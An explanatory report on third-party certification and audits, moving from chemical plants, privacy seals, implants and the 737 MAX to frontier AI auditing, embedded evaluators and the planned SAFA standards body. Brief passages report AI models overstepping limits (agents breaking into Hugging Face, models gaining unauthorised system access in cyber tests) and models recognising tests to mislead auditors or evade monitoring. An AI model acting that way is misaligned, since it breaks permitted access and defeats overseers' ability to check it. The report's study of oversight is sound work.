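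Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification affected emissions, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Industry-wide new laws and cleaner technology would affect both groups, so the difference between the two changes should reflect certification. They found no statistically discernible effect on average, and got the same result from several models with different assumptions.

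In a draft of the study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) show how a simple comparison can make certification look more effective than it was. Across 935 plants, certification appeared to have cut emissions by about 58,000 pounds per plant. But members' plants emitted more to begin with, so they cut more pounds even though their emissions fell at about the same percentage rate as non-members'. The draft also contained hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, but the published study includes those years and its average effect is indistinguishable from zero.

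The results for accidents were no better. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same kind of comparison on 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms, and found that certification had no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. There may have been little left to gain, because Li and colleagues' 2014 draft found that members were no longer significantly safer than other plants between 1995 and 2010. Rivals may have caught up, and by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

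These results don't prove that certification had no effect. Emissions vary a lot from year to year, so a modest improvement could go unnoticed. The 2013 draft also left out plants that joined or left the programme. If the prospect of an audit drove careless companies to leave, membership would have become a better guide to a company's conduct even if no remaining plant had changed. This kind of comparison would not detect that change.

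What the auditors certified probably matters more. Vidovic and colleagues explain in the draft that a management standard requires a company to have processes for setting and meeting environmental goals, but not to reach a particular level of emissions. An auditor could find a target, a responsible manager and tidy records at a plant whose emissions had barely fallen. Members had to show progress, but toward goals they had largely chosen themselves.

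The penalties hadn't changed much either. King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose explicit sanctions. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute had twice given its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Certification gave the chemical industry better-informed outsiders but no regulator ready to act on what they found. The disappointing results are therefore good evidence against adding a process certificate to a code with weak penalties, but much weaker evidence against inspectors who test the product or can get a plant closed.

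### ISO 14001 and obeying the law

The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way of correcting problems. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. Even so, the evidence for this standard is more encouraging.

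Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as violating air pollution rules. Certification reduced that share by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months out of 24. This is a large effect, since the average facility spent only 2.7 months in violation. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about a week to almost three and a half months.

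To correct for selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated which facilities would seek certification, using their size, emissions, past violations and other characteristics, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. The adjustment assumes that a facility's emissions affect its decision to get certified but don't directly affect its legal record, because American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting. This assumption is debatable, since a heavy polluter may attract closer inspection. They report that the result holds without it, but the correction then depends on an assumption about the distribution of the statistical errors, and 151 certified facilities is a small sample for such a correction.

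The regulators who recorded the violations also knew and respected the standard. Potoski and Prakash spoke to nine of them, and all nine thought a certificate indicated some commitment to the environment. If officials gave certified facilities the benefit of the doubt, recorded violations would fall without any change in conduct. One official called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" but said very few regulators would give its holders an automatic pass, so leniency probably explains only part of the effect.

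Later researchers disagreed about whether certification was linked to lower emissions. According to the review in the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, Toffel (2006) found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions, which fell further the longer a facility stayed certified. But King and colleagues (2005) found that a certificate mainly showed that a facility was working on its management system, and that it was not correlated with lower emissions.

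These results may differ from those in the chemical industry because companies chose ISO 14001 for themselves, while the association required all its members to be certified. A system for finding problems may help a manager who already wants to run a cleaner plant, but a manager who only wants to keep the company's membership can just complete the paperwork. If so, making certification compulsory would reach more companies but have less effect on each one.

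Air pollution rules also include procedural requirements. Some companies break them because nobody noticed a deadline or knew about a permit condition, and a management system is well suited to preventing that. In an AI company, such a system could stop a team from forgetting the biological test in the rush before a launch, but it would do little about a test that was too easy.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

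TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, so simple hobby pages in the uncertified group don't fully explain it.

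Edelman measured trustworthiness with SiteAdvisor, a service that used robots to check downloads for spyware and to enter single-use email addresses on websites to see whether spam followed. His online summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, covers more than 500,000 popular sites. Of those with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% failed by this measure. Although most certified sites passed, seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious.

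Weak entry standards explain how this could happen. According to Benjamin Edelman, TRUSTe issued certificates without substantial verification, so its seal attracted sites that planned to send spam, which had more to gain from looking respectable than well-known shops did. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better. Edelman (2006) also blamed the fact that certifiers were paid for issuing certificates but not for rejecting applicants.

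TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is another reason for caution. But if SiteAdvisor was too harsh, it should have been too harsh on uncertified sites as well, and that wouldn't produce a twofold difference. TRUSTe's point about privacy is stronger, because a site could follow its published privacy policy and still send unwanted email if the policy allowed it. TRUSTe could then defend its decision to certify the site, but most visitors would have understood the seal to mean something else.

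This study compares different sites, so it can't show whether getting the seal made any of them behave worse, but it does show that a lax certificate can be misleading.

### Certifying a process or testing a product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system, as European law required. PIP nevertheless filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court convicted the company's founder in 2013.

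A German patient sued the certifier, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's 2017 judgment, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. The court held that the law at the time imposed no general duty on certifiers to inspect records, test devices or visit unannounced. A certifier had to take further steps only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

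PIP's quality system could look sound because the company lied about what went into its implants. A laboratory could have found that the gel was wrong by cutting open an implant from a hospital's stock. Certifiers face several trade-offs in choosing whether to examine a process or a product.

| | Process certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Procedures, records and staff responsibilities | The implant or AI model itself |
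| How an assessor might have caught PIP | By comparing its gel purchases with its sales of implants | By analysing the gel in an implant taken from normal stock |
| Common weakness | The firm sets easy goals or falsifies its records | The test misses the danger, or the firm supplies a special sample |
| When the product changes | The certificate can stay valid | Someone has to test again |

Testing the product is harder for AI than for implants. A chemist can establish what kind of silicone an implant contains, but no comparable analysis shows how much help a model would give someone trying to make a biological weapon. PIP had to deceive its auditors, whereas a model that recognises a test can mislead auditors even if its developer is honest. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate for one version could soon be out of date, though a process certificate at least covers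 how a company handles each new version.

The main certificate now available to AI companies covers their management processes. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and review its own performance. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers and which safeguards to use, but must justify leaving out any safeguard on the standard's list. An auditor reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records to see whether it follows its written procedures, but doesn't have to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

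Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates for particular cloud or AI services. The standard is too new for the kind of long before-and-after study researchers did on Responsible Care, but it has the features that made that programme's certificates weak. Companies set their own goals, and a company that loses its certificate can keep selling its models unless its customers or the law require one.

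A business customer can reasonably infer from such a certificate that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and keeps records of how the company deals with them. If the company's procedure required a biological test before every launch, an auditor might also discover that a team had skipped it. But the company could run an easy test, record a reassuring result, have a manager accept the remaining risk and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a developer to promise that it will withhold a dangerous model. Nor did it require Anthropic to keep its pause pledge, which the company dropped thirteen months after announcing its certificate.

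## Can an auditor paid by the developer be independent?

Companies usually pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire a private pollution auditor, but let each plant choose the auditor and agree the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did.

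The regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report by these auditors. Of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, but only 41 were within the limit. Even if all 41 were among the 93, a plant with a clean report had only a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for plants overall. Some auditors had apparently taken no readings.

The researchers tried out a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants moved to the new system and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

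- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the normal differences between plants. The state regulator received the audit reports and could punish offenders, so a plant had more reason to clean up once its auditor told the truth. No regulator played this role for the certifiers of the American chemical industry.

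Every plant in the new system received all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show what random assignment, pooled payment or re-checks would achieve alone. It does show that reforming an audit market can change how plants behave as well as what auditors report. Most of the evidence on certification does not establish an effect on behaviour.

### Boeing's in-house checkers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on checkers even closer to the company. It let Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, approve much of the 737 MAX airliner's design on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

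The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its final report on the plane in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing did not share the result with the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

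The FAA didn't look closely enough to make up for this. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found in 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

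Nobody independently re-checked the safety assessment for MCAS in its final form, a safeguard the FAA had the legal power to provide. Congress later required the FAA to approve the new people Boeing picked to act on the agency's behalf. This reduces Boeing's control over the checkers, but Boeing still pays them.

The FAA had delegated work like this for decades while airliners became very safe, so the case doesn't prove that checkers on a company's payroll always fail. But an AI developer's own staff could easily be in a similar position. If they saw a worrying result from a biological test a week before launch, they would have to report it to the people who decide their promotions.

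### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside audits of AI developers, and cites the 737 MAX as a warning about self-certification. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that launched the same month as the plan, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profits that already assess AI models and would get more work if developers adopted the plan.

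Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

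An audit of a single model can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an auditor confirms that a public chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons. The developer's own researchers may be using a version without those refusals, on computers from which it could be stolen. The developer may also loosen a filter on the public version a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts they depend on change.

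They propose four levels of assurance, with rough estimates of the cost.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
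| 3 | Several years | All models, staff, decisions and internal messages about safety | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of that plus the hardware, with inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at level 1 could run its own biological test on the model, but would have to trust the company's account of almost everything else. At level 2, it could also repeat some of the company's own biological tests and check whether managers followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers, and that the leading ones reach level 2 soon. They consider level 1 the highest level anyone had reached by the end of 2025, and doubt that levels 3 and 4 are technically feasible yet.

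The proposed rules on independence become stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Audit firms should avoid depending on one client, keep audits separate from consulting work and publish their financial ties. People who move between an auditor and a developer should wait before working on that developer's audits. A body modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors would inspect the audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

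Brundage and colleagues' plan is weakest on payment. Only level 3 requires someone other than the developer to pay. They discuss payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because there is so little evidence. Gujarat is one of the few places that have tested an alternative to payment by the audited company. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026, but by then Anthropic had agreed to pay one of its own evaluators.

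### What reviewers could see before the pledges

An auditor can depend on a developer for more than payment. According to its list of updates, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it hardly needs a developer's fee. But it can't review an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and a reviewer that embarrasses a developer may worry about losing access to the next model.

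METR's contracts have varied a lot. In 2025 it reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain an openly released model, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous uses. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and that a confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. In a review for Anthropic that autumn, METR (2025) got unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

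A reviewer given access on a company's terms can still write a critical report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small survey of how people used the model. METR published this criticism and later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. A developer can evidently accept public criticism, at least from a reviewer it has other reasons to want.

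METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. According to METR, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. METR also said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

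Lack of time can limit a review as much as secrecy. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially got two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They therefore had at most 18 person-days there to review a huge volume of records. The reviewers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six days was probably enough to establish that something had gone badly wrong, but not to clear OpenAI of serious problems.

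Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, also sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them computers that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive parts. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

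### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The White House accord later that month also called for an outside auditor or evaluator.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose its fee and damage a valuable partnership if it wrote a harsh report, so it has a much larger conflict of interest than an auditor that has no other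 business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see a few categories of information, including customer data, lawyers' communications and model architecture, though Anthropic says it will try to share architectural details where the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

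METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is on the lowest tier. It does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. This restriction may be justified, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help an attacker. But if SecureBio found a biological test inadequate, Anthropic could stop it from publishing that finding. METR might still learn of the problem inside the company, unless the problem fell into one of the excluded categories.

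On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
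|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public findings about internal-only models |
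| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's rules on publication are partly reasonable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was serious.

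These terms don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access, since employees don't need a special agreement to talk to their colleagues. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could answer their assigned questions well without learning that a team had skipped a biological test.

OpenAI had dismissed three employees some weeks earlier, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if staff are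 afraid to talk to them.

### Random assignment, pooled payment, re-checks and liability

Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. If three of ten qualified auditors were lenient, a careless developer could always hire one of them, but random assignment would give it only a 30% chance of getting one. The AI industry barely has ten qualified auditors, and they aren't interchangeable. Randomly assigning a specialist in AI deception to judge a biological test would be worse than letting the developer choose. Random assignment might still work between teams with the same speciality. Otherwise an outside body could choose the auditor, which would remove the developer's influence without requiring a large pool. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already approve the choice of reviewers for the company's risk reports, though the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

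Pooled payment looks affordable. If ten developers each needed an audit costing $5 million a year, the fund would have to collect $50 million a year, which is less than METR alone raised in six months. The obstacle is that somebody needs the authority to make every developer contribute, which is also why the payment rules for the auditors that California will designate under SB 813 matter. But pooled payment wouldn't have helped METR in 2025, when OpenAI had to approve its post, because the contract gave OpenAI that power. In Gujarat, the plants could not turn away the auditor they were assigned. A fund for AI audits would need a similar right of entry, because otherwise a developer could still refuse to let the auditor in.

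The Gujarat and 737 MAX cases both support re-checks, which are probably the easiest remedy for AI companies to adopt now. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's work, or confirm that a developer had fixed the flaws it said it had fixed. In one respect, AI is easier to re-check than chimney smoke, which changes from day to day, because a developer can store the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, along with its settings. A dishonest auditor could not then blame a different result on a change in the model.

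Re-checks work less well when honest testers can disagree. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. If two teams reached different conclusions about how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, the supervisor could not assume that one had lied. It would have to look for signs of dishonesty that are easier to detect, such as a test that the auditor reported but never ran. The Gujarat bonus for accuracy would also be hard to copy, because whoever pays it must first know the right answer.

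The evidence for liability is weaker. The Gujarat experiment didn't test it, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid the company's true condition despite the threat of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues instead treat Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite research that found financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their reports, so some personal responsibility may help.

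Too much liability could drive away the auditors the public most needs. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 to review a model and has a one in 1,000 chance of having to pay $1 billion after a disaster. Its expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee, so it will decline the job or check only the safest models. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. It would make sense to punish an auditor for reporting a test it never ran, since an honest auditor can easily avoid that liability, but not for missing something in a sound test.

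### Scarce auditors and sensitive access

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the end of 2025. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30, possibly its entire staff. Its new funding will help, but it has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers, and many of those experts own shares in the companies they would audit. If a law required in-depth audits of every developer next year, many of those audits would probably be shallow.

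The shortage of experts is a good reason to start with the most capable developers, but not to let them choose and pay their auditors, since that wouldn't create any more experts. If anything, the shortage strengthens the case for an outside body to assign the few good auditors.

Deep access also creates security risks. Someone given access could leak secrets to a rival, or a thief could steal them from the auditor. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. In tests of hacking ability, the models themselves may also act outside the permitted scope. OpenAI disclosed that its models and those of another lab had sometimes done so in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute that began in July. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic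 Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests after its own models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and resumed them with new controls. The pause was sensible, but it shows that a developer can decide when outside testing stops and starts.

Developers and evaluators have found ways to reduce these risks. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's computers and doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Secure computing can also protect each side's secrets from the other. MINT Research reports that in one such arrangement, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues say Anthropic and the UK institute have tried similar technology, but only on small systems that no customers were using.

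The security objection is strongest against letting auditors take a model's weights away, and against hacking tests that might spread to real networks. It is much weaker against letting auditors read test records and interview staff on the developer's premises. An auditor could find out whether the developer had run its biological test, and whether anyone had overruled the result, without access to the weights.

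## Who would write the standards, and is enough known to write them?

An auditor who works inside a developer's office still needs standards to judge the developer by. The international standards organisations could write them, as could their European counterparts or a new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. The established organisations let many countries object to a draft, which makes them slow. The planned body could move much faster, but three of the companies it would judge are designing it. Whoever writes the standards, nobody can yet measure some of the dangers precisely enough to set a limit.

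### How a formal standard gets made

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies, one from each country. A joint subcommittee of the two wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that some AI companies are certified as meeting. Each country casts one vote, and companies send experts through their national body but have no vote themselves.

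A draft normally goes through these stages:

1. A member proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the countries voting have to agree, and several have to commit experts to the work.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's member countries comment, and the experts revise it.
4. All national bodies get 12 weeks to vote on the revised draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it.
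5. The national bodies vote once more, over eight weeks, on a final draft. The committee can skip this vote if the previous one went well.
6. ISO and the IEC publish the standard, and members review it at least every five years.

ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years. A standard biological test proposed in December 2026 would therefore be ready around the end of 2029, several generations of models later.

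Most of that time is spent on comments, which the drafters have to answer. A small country can point out a loophole before anyone relies on the text, and no single company can force through its own wording. But drafters often settle disagreements by choosing wording everyone can accept, which may partly explain why ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set their own goals.

The European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, follow similar stages, although larger countries' votes count for more. Harmonised standards, which give firms that follow them a presumption of legal compliance, also require a request from the European Commission. After publication, the Commission checks the text and decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

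### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were to support the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a medical device. The joint committee missed the deadline of the end of April 2025. Its first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so on 30 October 2025.

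That same month, CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to publish the most delayed standards straight after a successful enquiry, without the final vote. Skipping that vote saves months and removes one of the national bodies' two chances to reject a text. CEN and CENELEC also assigned small groups of experts to finish the drafts. The aim was to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission would then have to assess and cite each standard before firms using it gained a presumption of compliance.

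The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without an accepted way to show it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date partly to the availability of standards and other guidance. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set fixed dates instead. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit were postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

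The missing standards were the main official reason for the postponement, but they may also have been a convenient one, since more than 40 European companies had called for a two-year pause in July 2025. If a legal duty takes effect only once a standard is ready, companies whose experts sit on the committee can gain time when drafting is slow, even if none of them is stalling. Fixed dates weaken the incentive to delay, because a late standard no longer postpones the duty unless legislators change the law again.

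These standards mostly concern particular uses of AI. A developer worried that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon will find little in them about where to set the limit.

### From a federal watchdog to SAFA

The plan for a body devoted to frontier models began in July 2026 with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The American standards body he proposed would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model scoring above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would share such models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release.

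Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has called for a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, the body would test for cyber and biological dangers and for attempts by models to get around their safeguards. It would update the tests every quarter and cover open and closed models from any country.

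Hassabis wrote that developers would submit models "up to 30 days" before release. This wording sets a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before launch would comply. Fortune (2026) instead reported that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a tougher approach, with a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which from its first day could block a release.

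For a few weeks it looked as if Washington might adopt a version of Hassabis' idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In June, American export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request. A permanent body with known rules would at least be more predictable, so companies had their own reasons to want one.

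The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

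The result was a plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the original report, described SAFA as a body the companies would create "on their own, without government oversight". So the companies kept Hassabis' comparison with a financial regulator but dropped the government supervision it had included.

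李 lists four jobs for SAFA:

- support for outside tests of models before release
- rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- detail on how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- a system for qualifying independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre, CAISI. But industry insiders worried that it lacked the expertise and money to test increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

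The people being discussed to lead it came from both political parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, though they reportedly hadn't contacted everyone on the list.

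Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers with relevant expertise but also potential conflicts of interest. Barnes runs METR, which might need SAFA's approval as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Either could recuse themselves from particular decisions, but the field is so small that almost any qualified candidate will have a similar problem.

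SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so these companies could come under its standards later. Nobody had settled who could become a member.

SAFA should be treated as a plan whose terms could still change, because most of the detail comes from one report with unnamed sources. The Information gave a target launch date of late 2026 or early 2027, and in late September the working group was still discussing SAFA's leaders, members and basic functions. A news aggregator said in October that SAFA had already launched, but that is probably a garbled version of the plan. The firmest public confirmation comes from OpenAI, which said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that it was working with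 the other two companies on the idea.

### What FINRA and the nuclear operators had behind them

SAFA's stated model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes them. The industry pays for it, but its authority comes from federal law.

A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks a rule, and can bar individual brokers from working for any member. A firm can't avoid this by resigning, because it would then lose the right to do most of its business.

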